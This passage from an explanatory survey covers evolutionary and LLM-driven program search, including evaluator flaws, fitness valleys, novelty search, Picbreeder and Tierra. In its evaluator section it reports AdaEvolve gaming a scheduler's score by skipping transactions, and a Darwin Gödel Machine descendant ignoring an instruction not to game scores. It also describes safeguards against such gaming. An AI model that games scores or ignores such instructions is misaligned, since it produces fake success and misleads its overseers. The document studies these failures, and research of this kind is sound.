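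In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared methods on an equal budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system, on four of the nine. A second simple method matched or beat it on six. This method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, and asked for new ones. It keeps inheritance but does almost no selection until the researcher picks the final winner, so its success suggests that building on earlier work matters more than choosing parents carefully.

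The evidence is limited because the budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. However, both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems when each method could generate 50 programs. AlphaEvolve did better than the simple methods on the mathematical problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found an arrangement of 593, while none of the $20 searches got beyond 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

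### What the archive and selection add

Zhang and colleagues tested parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine by removing them. In one version, the original agent made every change, and progress soon levelled off. Another version had no archive, so each change built on the latest working agent and one bad change held back everything after it. The full system did better than both. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. This is good evidence for keeping an archive in a search of this kind, although a single run took about two weeks, which makes the experiment hard to repeat. Neither version tests whether many independent attempts to improve the first agent would have done as well.

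Pelleriti and colleagues analyzed 121 runs of four other systems, each lasting 100 iterations. The winning program typically descended from the starting program in only four to six steps, so most proposals were not among its ancestors. About 30% of the lines added during a typical run were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to improve the score.

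Tuning a program's settings doesn't require a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical problems and tuned their settings with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses earlier scores to choose which values to try next. With only 24 tests per program, this tuning matched or beat the evolutionary run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. In these cases, evolution was useful mainly for finding a good structure early, and ordinary tuning could have replaced much of the later search.

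People also contribute a lot before the search begins. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing with and without expert hints in the prompt. It reached the best result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one without them. They also reformulated the uncertainty inequality problem, where the goal is to make a bound as low as possible. Every method had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the reformulation, which let the search consider a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. This change therefore lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the original search had.

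### Dependence on the evaluator

Novikov and colleagues restrict AlphaEvolve to problems where a program can grade the answers. Mathematics and software performance are suitable because a computer can check that packed circles don't overlap or measure how long a calculation takes. Tasks that need manual experiments are outside its scope, because each of the thousands of candidates would need its own experiment.

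Even in suitable fields, the evaluator may miss something that people take for granted. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. If the evaluator omits a constraint, a search can score much higher by violating it. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, describe an evaluator for scheduling database transactions whose score is a million divided by one more than the total running time. A schedule that included all 100 transactions in each batch took 227 units and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve found a program that scheduled only one transaction from each batch, which took 46 units and scored 21,277 because the evaluator never checked that the schedule was complete.

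Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with this trick, so a researcher who did a single run would probably have missed it, but one who kept the best of 40 would have chosen it. When the team later required complete schedules, AdaEvolve's advantage over sampling on this task fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. More searching makes such gaps in the evaluator more likely to affect the result, much as Lo and Zhao found for a wrong target.

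A noisy evaluator can also mislead a search. Suppose 50 agent designs each have a true accuracy of 40% and take a 100-question test. By chance alone, the best score will be about 51%. Gideoni and colleagues found this kind of error when they evolved agents for competition mathematics, using about that many designs and questions. The winners' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on a new test, compared with about five for a simple majority vote over several answers. The majority vote also beat all the winners. Retesting the most promising designs on more questions helped the search pick a better one.

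A November 2026 search for agent memory designs shows how developers now try to protect the evaluator. In *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution*, Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that store past conversations and retrieve what a language model needs to answer questions about them. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed one new program in each of 20 steps, and a second agent studied the failures. On the LoCoMo benchmark, the language model answered 87.9% of questions correctly with the best program, compared with 80.8% with the best of five human-designed memory systems. Ding and colleagues did not compare the search with independent sampling.

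The researchers used several safeguards. In the prompt, they told the proposing model, "DO NOT hardcode shortcuts that game search-set scores." The evolved code could not change the model that gave the final answers or that model's instructions. The search used only two of LoCoMo's ten conversations, and the other eight stayed hidden until it had finished. The researchers then read the code of the leading programs and excluded impractical ones, such as those that passed the whole conversation history through a language model for every question.

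The instruction is probably the weakest of these safeguards, since a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine ignored a similar one. Hidden conversations are a better protection, because a program that memorised answers will fail on them. The hidden conversations also helped to choose the final winner, however, so its score may still be a little too high. The best program evolved on LoCoMo scored 65.5% on a second benchmark. That was higher than the five human-designed systems but no better than simply retrieving similar messages, which scored 66%.

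None of these measures would reveal a fault in the grading. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, graded the answers to both the search questions and the hidden ones. On LoCoMo, it was instructed to be generous and accept any answer that touched on the same topic as the correct one. A memory program that encouraged vague answers could therefore score well on both sets, and detecting this would require a stricter judge or a person reading the answers.

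## Which properties selection can reach

Even a perfect evaluator can reward only the candidates that a search produces. The claim that selection can reach a property, such as chess skill or a habit of admitting mistakes, therefore combines three separate claims.

1. Some genotype in the space has the property.
2. A path leads to it from the starting point, made of steps that variation can produce and selection will keep.
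3. The path is short enough to follow in the time available.

Selection may fail to reach a property even when some design in the search space has it. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any function. Some setting of the weights may therefore play excellent chess, but a search still has to find it. The room robot that had to alternate its turns failed because no controller without memory can do that, so the search space contained no solution. More often, a solution exists but is hard to reach.

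### Five bits that must change together

In the easiest of the hundred-bit problems, the score is the number of correct bits. If strings with 96 to 99 correct bits score zero instead, while the complete target still scores 100, the search climbs to 95 in roughly 600 trials and then stops. To go further, it would have to correct the last five bits in a single step. Biologists call such a range of low scores a fitness valley.

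At the usual mutation rate of 1/100, the chance of flipping exactly those five bits is (1/100)⁵ × (99/100)⁹⁵, or about 1 in 26 billion, so the search would need about 26 billion trials on average to cross the valley. Without the valley, changing the same five bits would take about 600 trials. At a microsecond per test, crossing the valley would take about seven hours. At a minute per test, as with the room robot, it would take almost 50,000 years. Each further bit that has to change at the same time multiplies the number of trials by about 100.

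A higher mutation rate helps a little. With an average of five flips per copy, the wait falls to about 420 million trials. But the higher rate also reduces the chance of repairing one particular bit without disturbing the others, from 1 in 270 to 1 in 3,200, which makes the rest of the climb much slower. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no mutation rate is best for every landscape.

Recombination can help far more. Suppose two populations evolve separately and both stop at 95 correct bits. If their errors fall at random, there is a 77% chance that their best strings have no wrong bits in common. The two strings then differ in ten places, and a child that takes each bit from either parent at random has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right. This works only because the parents have different errors. If a mechanism needs the same five parts in every individual, and having only some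 of them is harmful, both parents lack all five and recombination cannot supply them.

A better encoding can remove the valley. If one digit of the genotype switched all five bits, the step would take about 270 trials. A changing environment can also remove the valley temporarily, by rewarding the intermediate strings long enough for some candidates to cross. The designers of Avida, an artificial-life program, deliberately did something similar when they rewarded simple functions that a complex one could build on.

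### When a score gives no direction

In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant asked more generally which behaviours selection can reach in a reasonable time. In his model, every situation *x* has a best response *f*(*x*), which is either +1 or −1, and an organism's genotype determines its response *r*(*x*). The organism's performance is the average of *f*(*x*) · *r*(*x*) over the situations it meets. This is 1 if the organism always responds correctly, 0 if it is right half the time, and −1 if it is always wrong.

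In each generation the organism has a limited number of mutants, and each mutant meets a limited number of situations. Selection keeps a mutant that does measurably better or, if none does, one that does about as well. A class of behaviours is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any behaviour *f* in the class using resources that grow polynomially with the problem size *n*, meaning no faster than a fixed power such as *n*² or *n*³.

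The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman later proved that evolution in this model is exactly as powerful as a restricted kind of learning. The learner can only propose a function φ and receive an estimate of the average of φ(*x*) · *f*(*x*), which measures how well the proposal correlates with the right answers. It never sees a situation together with its right answer. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states that any class learnable from such correlations can also evolve, given a suitable genotype and mutation rule, and that any class that can evolve can be learned from correlations.

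Some useful behaviours pass this test. Suppose an organism should act only when two lights are both on. An organism that watches only one light responds correctly in three of the four cases, so it has an advantage over one that guesses, and a mutant that watches both does better still. Valiant proved that such "and" rules can evolve when all inputs are equally likely.

Selection cannot reach parity functions, which depend on whether an odd number of inputs in some subset are on. Suppose an organism should act when exactly one of two lights is on. If it watches only one light, it responds correctly in two cases out of four, the same as guessing. With 100 lights, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, and any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. If the right subset has 50 lights, an organism that watches 49 of them scores no better than one that watches none.

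Cleverer proposals hardly help. The squared correlations between any one proposal and all the parity functions add up to at most 1, so at most 10,000 of the functions can have a correlation of 0.01 or above. If the estimates cannot detect smaller correlations, each proposal rules out at most 10,000 of about 10³⁰ possibilities, and the search needs about 10²⁶ proposals. A learner who sees individual cases can solve the same problem easily. Each case with its right answer gives an equation about which lights matter, and this information is lost when the results are averaged into a score. Slightly more than a hundred random cases usually give enough equations to find the subset.

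The usual ways of crossing a fitness valley do not make parity evolvable. Feldman's theorem covers every encoding and mutation rule that a computer can run in polynomial time, and recombined offspring would still be scored only by a correlation. Slow changes in the environment do not help, since *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that the same classes are evolvable whether or not the target drifts. A different penalty for errors does not help either. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, found that scoring graded responses by their squared error allows a large family of methods in which performance improves steadily, but (*f* − *r*)² equals *f*² − 2*fr* + *r*², so its average still depends on *f* only through the correlation.

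Selection can reach a parity function through a series of quite different targets. If it first rewards the parity of one light, then of two, and so on, the organism can find each new light by trying at most 100 mutants, so a function of 50 lights takes at most 5,000. But someone has to know the answer to arrange this series, unless the environment happens to supply it. Selection might also produce an organism that learns from individual cases during its lifetime, which Valiant's model doesn't cover because its organisms have fixed responses. Few practical tasks are as hard to select for as parity, but the theorem shows that even a perfectly accurate score can fail to guide a search.

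### Paths too long to climb

A search can also fail when every step is an improvement. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) studied the NK model, a standard model of fitness landscapes in which the fitness contribution of each of *N* genes depends on that gene and *K* others. Biologists had generally assumed that a population on such a landscape soon reaches a local peak, a genotype that no single change improves. They worried mainly that the population would get stuck on a low peak.

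Artem Kaznatcheev proved that when *K* is 2 or more, some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a local peak is exponentially long. If the length doubled with every two genes, for instance, a path would take about a thousand steps with 20 genes and about a million billion with 100. A stronger result holds if some local search problems have no fast solution, which is a standard but unproved assumption. In that case, no evolutionary process, with or without recombination, can quickly reach a local peak on every landscape with *K* = 2.

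These results cover the worst cases, and typical landscapes may be much easier. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) explains that very long paths can occur even on a landscape with a single peak, where getting stuck is impossible, but leaves open how much they matter in practice. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) gives a condition that rules them out. Two genes interact strongly if one determines whether a change in the other is good or bad. If the network of these interactions is a tree, with no loops, any series of uphill steps reaches a local peak in a small number of steps. An engineer who can choose an encoding with few interactions may therefore avoid the problem. Kaznatcheev also assumes that the landscape never changes, whereas a changing environment could move a peak closer or further away.

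Engineers can often accept a population that never reaches a fitness peak, because a population on a very long slope keeps improving. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* connects such landscapes with open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of things. Long paths are a serious obstacle only when the intended property appears near the peak.

### Searching for novelty

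Many scores steer selection in the wrong direction. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. You escape by first pushing your fingers together, but a score for how far apart they are would reward pulling. Objectives like this are deceptive because the intermediate stages that lead to success, called stepping stones, score worse than the dead ends.

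Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots that had to find their way through mazes. Robots were usually scored on how close to the goal they finished, measured in a straight line. On the hard maze, this score rewarded robots for entering a dead end near the goal, which they could leave only by moving further away from it.

Novelty search rewards robots for finishing in new places, not for approaching the goal. The program keeps an archive of earlier finishing places and scores each new robot by the average distance from its own finishing place to the nearest few in the archive and the current population. If the three nearest are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, for example, the score is 2. A robot that stops in the familiar dead end scores almost nothing, while one that reaches an unvisited corridor scores well and has offspring that can explore further. The program uses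 the goal only to check whether a robot has arrived. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In another experiment, it evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those selected for distance travelled.

Novelty search is less like random search than it sounds, because it treats the huge number of networks that drive the robot into the same wall as one behaviour. Once the search has used up the simple behaviours, a robot has to steer better to finish anywhere new. The advantage shrinks when there are too many behaviours to try, and *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that the search can then spend most of its resources in unproductive regions. A maze with 400 distinguishable places has 400 possible behaviours if behaviour is described by where the robot finishes, but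 up to about 10²⁶ if it is described by a sequence of ten positions. Lehman and Stanley's result held up when they described behaviour in more detail, though the walls of a maze rule out most such sequences.

The gap between 39 runs and 3 also depends on comparison with a weak method. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) observes that most studies of this kind compare diverse search with search on a single objective, and few compare it with methods that pursue several objectives or several peaks at once. Straight-line distance is also a poor score for a maze. Distance along the corridors would lead a robot steadily to the goal, but calculating it requires knowing the route.

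AlphaEvolve uses MAP-Elites to keep variety among its programs. *Evolving Flying Machines in Minecraft Using Quality Diversity* (2023) explains that MAP-Elites keeps only the best solution in each niche. If height and weight define the niches for walking robots, a heavy robot that is the best in its niche survives even if all the light ones walk better, and its descendants may become good light robots.

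Such changes of direction can be common. *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026) used a classifier to sort evolved sounds into classes and kept a champion for each. On average, a class had 34.3 new champions during a run, and 63.2% of these were offspring of another class's champion. An earlier study found only 17.9%, so the benefit evidently varies a lot between tasks.

### Picbreeder

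The best-known search without a target was a website where people bred pictures, described by Secretan, Beato and colleagues in *Picbreeder*. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new set of mutated offspring. Visitors could publish pictures they liked, and anyone could then breed from them. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, use a record of 9,758 pictures published between 2008 and about 2016, including butterflies, faces, cars and a skull.

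A small neural network drew each picture by computing the colour at each point from the point's coordinates and its distance from the centre. Networks started simple and grew as mutations added neurons and connections. This encoding made good changes much easier to find. If the genotype had listed the 16,384 pixels of a 128 × 128 picture separately, reshaping both wings of a butterfly in the same way would have taken hundreds of coordinated mutations. In a Picbreeder network, a neuron that responds equally to the left and right sides can make everything built on it symmetrical. One mutation can then reshape both wings, so evolution doesn't have to cross a wide valley.

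In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to evolve six of these pictures again. They kept Picbreeder's encoding and mutations but replaced the human choices with a score for resemblance to the original picture. They did 20 runs for each picture, with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations. The table gives averages for the successful runs.

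| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations: original | Generations: targeted | Connections: original | Connections: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | – | 57 | – |

The skull's original line of descent took 74 generations of 15 pictures, or 1,110 pictures, while each of the 20 failed runs tested 4.5 million. The skull's ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which visitors chose because they liked them. A score for resemblance to a skull would have rejected these pictures, and Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate score would have rejected them even more firmly.

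The figure of 1,110 understates how hard the skull was to find, because it counts only the ancestors of a picture that people noticed afterwards. Visitors also bred thousands of pictures that were not skulls. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding the skull from scratch on purpose would be virtually impossible. Estimates based on human evolution face the same objection about observation selection.

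Search towards a target can still succeed despite these failures. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) found that search which keeps many different good solutions was far better at matching Picbreeder images than search on resemblance alone. Gradient-based training can copy the skull almost perfectly by reducing pixel errors, if someone first supplies a suitable network. Whether a score is deceptive therefore depends partly on what kinds of changes the search can make.

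### Giving up the choice of result

Searches without a target can reach things that a direct search misses, but the designer loses control over what they find. Woolley and Stanley report that new visitors to Picbreeder often found an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations if they had no particular aim, whereas trying to breed a flower or a butterfly was futile. This was fine for a website whose visitors enjoyed surprises, but a developer who wants an AI system that admits its mistakes needs the search to produce one that does. Identifying a success was trivial in the maze, but this developer would also need a test that can pick out such a system.

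Someone or something must also decide which results are interesting. Picbreeder had no overall objective, but human taste influenced every generation. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site with AI models that can interpret images, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of human visitors. Each run published 2,000 pictures, one per session. The human collection scored higher on all four measures of quality and variety than the AI collections made with the default settings. The AI models kept returning to the same pictures and published dozens of nearly identical ones.

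Giving the models 1,000 different personalities made the collection more varied, raising a measure based on captions of the pictures from 0.696 to 0.734, slightly above the human collection's 0.730. But between 10% and 20% of the pictures were now noisy patterns with nothing recognisable in them, and Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns fool the models. Variety had replaced the target as the measure, so the system could still score well without achieving what people wanted.

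### Identical pictures from different networks

The internal structure of Picbreeder's networks also became better suited to further evolution, although nobody had asked for this. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) studied the change in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*. In many of the networks, changing one weight altered only one meaningful feature, such as the size of an apple or the angle of its stem. This capacity to produce useful variation is called evolvability, a looser sense of the word than Valiant's.

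*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares these networks with gradient-trained ones that draw the same pictures. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a network with the same structure random weights and trained it until its skull looked identical. They could see how each network built up its drawing because a neuron's response to every point can be shown as a picture.

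In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones, and some neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. The gradient-trained network showed symmetry only in its final output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the gradient-trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the gradient-trained organisation "fractured" because the network handles one regularity in several separate places, and "entangled" because features that should be independent affect one another.

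The history of the pictures may explain this. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a face, and looked like a face before they looked like a skull, so each new feature could build on the earlier ones. Gradient-based training fitted the network directly to the finished picture, and nothing required it to learn symmetry first.

Kumar and colleagues describe this as a toy domain. They analysed three pictures in depth, all notable successes from Picbreeder, and each network had only one picture to learn. The comparison also doesn't show that evolution organises networks better than gradients do. Woolley and Stanley's targeted runs used evolution too, and the networks they produced for the two simplest pictures had about four times as many connections as the originals. The poorer organisation may therefore be due more to training towards a fixed target than to using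 gradients.

The evidence about large models is only suggestive. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had no single method for addition. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean either that it had a single method or that it had learned more special cases.

Later experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice, at least in small networks. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly retrained networks on part of a picture and checked what happened to the rest. The Picbreeder networks forgot much less than gradient-trained ones when the change suited their organisation, as opening the skull's mouth does. Changes that didn't suit the organisation or were too large could still break it. Training new networks to copy the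 evolved organisation also reduced forgetting, which is good evidence that the organisation was responsible.

Evolution may not be necessary to obtain this kind of organisation. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress another's internal activity, and rewarded the other network for activity that was easy to compress. Gradient-based training then produced visibly more regular networks for drawing the butterfly. The method also helped a small language-model-style network learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. The network reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps a standard method needed. Kumar and colleagues had hinted that only an open-ended search might lead to such organisation. Designers now seem able to train for it directly as well, but they knew what to aim for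 because Picbreeder had already produced examples.

### Optimisation and new software

Researchers have long collected "human-competitive" results, in which an evolved design matches or beats the work of experts. Sceptics objected in 2018 that these results were optimisations, which improved solutions of a kind that people had already specified. They said evolution had never, without human help, written a substantial program from scratch, meaning one that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to write. One system took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by some stray characters, and about six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans".

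AutoML-Zero weakened this objection in 2020 by rediscovering neural networks without being given their structure. But its programs were short and used only basic mathematical instructions.

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine have gone much further, and some of the code they evolved would surely take a programmer more than an hour to write. But both started from working programs and relied on language models trained on human code. The objection therefore still holds for random changes, but no longer for evolutionary search in general.

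Optimisation and invention also overlap more than the objection assumes. AlphaEvolve found a new algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices through a search for methods that use fewer multiplications. Whether optimisation can produce something new depends on how wide the search space is and which steps the search can take. Language models make larger steps possible mainly where human programmers have combined similar edits before, so a property with no precedent in the models' training data may still be hard to reach.

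## What artificial life has evolved and where it has stopped

In most of the searches described so far, a designer's score or a person's taste decided which candidates reproduced. Artificial life can show what evolution does when nobody makes that choice. Since about 1990, researchers have released self-copying programs into simulated worlds, hoping that the programs would keep growing more complex, as life on Earth has. The programs have evolved things nobody planned, but in most of these worlds evolution then stopped producing anything new.

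### Tierra and its parasites

The best known of these worlds is Tierra, which Ray (1991) describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* as a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. It runs inside a real computer, so its programs cannot escape and spread as viruses. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could only copy itself. It finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory of that size, copies itself there and releases the copy to run independently. The programs take turns on the processor. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper begins deleting programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that make the most errors.

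Tierra flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3% and 8% of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error. It also flips bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate. These changes would break programs in most computer languages, so Ray designed one with only 32 instructions. A program refers to another piece of code by a short pattern rather than an address, and the computer looks nearby for the matching pattern.

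Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. In one case, one flipped bit changed the pattern marking the ancestor's copying routine into the pattern marking the program's end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much. Its offspring had no copying routine and could not reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it, so they used the copying routine of any full-length program within a few hundred instructions of them in memory.

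Some programs of 79 instructions were immune to this parasite, but a parasite of 51 instructions later overcame their immunity. Hyper-parasites then appeared. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions evolved among them that could reproduce only next to their own kind, by passing control back and forth. Finally, a cheater of 27 instructions appeared between two of these cooperators and intercepted the control as it passed.

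Ray had not designed any of these relationships. The parasites also helped to maintain variety. Ray started one community with programs of 20 different sizes and switched mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting mix, 15 of the 20 sizes survived for 35 million instructions.

Even so, the designer influenced the results through the rules of the world. If every program gets equal time, short ones spread because they finish copying sooner, but giving longer programs enough extra time favours them instead. The University of Delaware Messenger reported in 1992 that evolved programs ranged from 22 instructions to more than 23,000. When Ray set the rule to favour neither short nor long programs, they stayed near 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions of running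 time, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million. Two such populations later died out, probably because too few copies were accurate. At Tierra's mutation rates, there are between 0.4 and one copying errors per offspring for a program of 1,000 instructions.

Ray later wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra inevitably enters permanent stasis, and that its individual programs generally do not become more complex even while the community does. He tried to overcome this with a version that ran on a network of computers and was modelled on the origin of many-celled animals. The new ancestor had ten threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), which he compared to cells. Two threads copied the program and eight gathered data about other machines to find a good place to send the offspring, so there were two cell types. Over time the eight sensory threads divided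 their work between two groups, which made three types.

Ray called this a first indication that evolution in network Tierra could produce the kind of complexity he wanted. The indication is modest because he had supplied the first two types by hand. In the same paper he conceded that evolved programs had never held more than several thousand bits of genetic information, and that there was no evidence about whether digital evolution could approach the potential of organic evolution.

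### Avida's rewards

Avida, a descendant of Tierra, gives its programs tasks besides copying themselves. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how evolution produces a feature with many interdependent parts. Each world held 3,600 programs, and each new program replaced a neighbour or its parent. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing. A program received extra processor time if it read two 32-bit strings and output the correct result of a logic function.

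The hardest function was EQU, which gives 1 wherever the two strings agree. For 1100 and 1010, it gives 1001. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 where both strings have a 1 and 1 everywhere else, so all the other functions had to be built from it.

| Functions | NAND steps needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
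| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

A program could earn each reward only once, and only if all 32 digits were right. The rewards multiplied, so a program that performed all nine functions got 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as much processor time per instruction as one that performed none.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them. These populations tested more genotypes, about a billion in total, because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. They averaged 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million in the first 50. With no reward for partial success, evolving EQU was close to a needle-in-a-haystack search like the one in the hundred-bit problems.

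No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues removed the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions, in all 36 possible combinations, and ran ten populations for each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), which is not significantly below the original 46%.

Because the computer recorded every birth, the researchers could follow one successful lineage step by step. EQU appeared after 111 steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The program that first performed it had 60 instructions, and removing any of 35 of them destroyed the function. Simpler functions already used 22 of those 35. The mutation just before EQU disabled NAND and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried it. But when the researchers reversed that mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared. The lineage had therefore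 crossed a fitness valley, although the valley was only one step wide.

The experiment is strong evidence that mutation and selection can build a complex mechanism out of simpler ones. It also shows how much may depend on what the researchers reward. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer for biology, but the result is more mixed as evidence about engineering. The researchers didn't have to plan a route to EQU, because they rewarded every logic function of one or two inputs except simple repetition. But they had to know that complex logic functions are made of simple ones, and to set a higher reward for each extra step. Nobody has a list of the simple parts of intelligence comparable to the one anyone can write for logic.

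The list of rewarded functions also ended at EQU. In the lineage the team followed, every program from step 306 onwards performed all nine functions, so later programs could improve only in efficiency. In the 2003 review *Artificial life*, Bedau reports that rewarding such operations makes programs more complex, but that this progress eventually stops too.

### What counts as open-ended

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of things, but researchers disagree about what has to continue. In 1991 Ray called Tierra's evolution open-ended because it produced structures that nobody had designed, and its parasites fit that description. Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?* defines open-ended evolution as the capacity to create essentially endless complexity, and reported in 2023 that only Earth's biosphere was known to have it. According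 to *The Boundedness Illusion*, by Wiser, Dolson and colleagues, some researchers measure novelty and others complexity or diversity, but all of them want a system in which whatever they measure can accumulate indefinitely.

A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A program that prints random digits keeps producing new strings, but none of them does anything. Under another proposal, a system is open-ended if it always produces more when given more memory and time. This is easier to test than whether a system will go on forever, which no finite run can show.

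Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed measuring whether innovations keep arriving and keep being used. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) attaches a counter to each component of an evolving system, such as a genotype or a family of species. The counter goes up by one for every time step the component exists. Three statistics are calculated from *aᵢ*, the counter of component *i*.

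- Diversity, *D*, is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the sum of all the counters divided by *D*.
- New activity is the sum of the counters that lie between two limits, *a*₀ and *a*₁, divided by *D*. The lower limit excludes components that may have survived only by luck, and the upper limit excludes old ones.

Suppose three genotypes are present, with counters at 10, 200 and 900, and the limits are 100 and 300. Then *D* is 3, mean activity is 370, and new activity is 200/3, or about 67. Without the genotype at 200, new activity would be zero, because the genotype at 900 is an old success and the one at 10 is too new to have proved useful.

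A "neutral shadow" run beside the real system sets the lower limit. The shadow copies the timing of every birth and death but picks the parents at random, so nothing in it persists because it is useful. A component of the real system that lasts much longer than those in the shadow is probably useful.

| Class | New activity | Total activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive evolution | None | None beyond chance |
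| 2: bounded | Continues | Levels off |
| 3: unbounded | Continues | Keeps growing |

Bedau and colleagues applied this classification to Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate, and to families of animals in the fossil record. Echo was in class 2, its neutral shadow in class 1 and the fossil record in class 3. They suspected that no existing artificial system belonged in class 3. The comparison is rough, because the components were genotypes in Echo but families in the fossil record. The fossil record also had no neutral shadow, so they assumed that a family which lasted long enough to leave fossils must have been well adapted.

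### Whether Geb passes

*Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes Geb, an artificial world that Alastair Channon designed to improve on earlier ones. Geb is a grid of 20 by 20 squares with at most one agent in each. A small neural network controls each agent and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can turn, move forward, kill the agent in front or mate with it. Its genotype, which starts as a single bit and can lengthen, holds rules for growing the network. Which agents reproduce depends entirely on what they do to one another, as Geb has no score or list of rewarded tasks.

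Geb was in class 3 by the statistics of Bedau and colleagues, and Channon called it the first autonomous artificial system to pass their test. He then looked for faults in the test, and he thought the worst was how it used the shadow to correct for chance. He proposed correcting each component separately, and Geb also passed the revised test.

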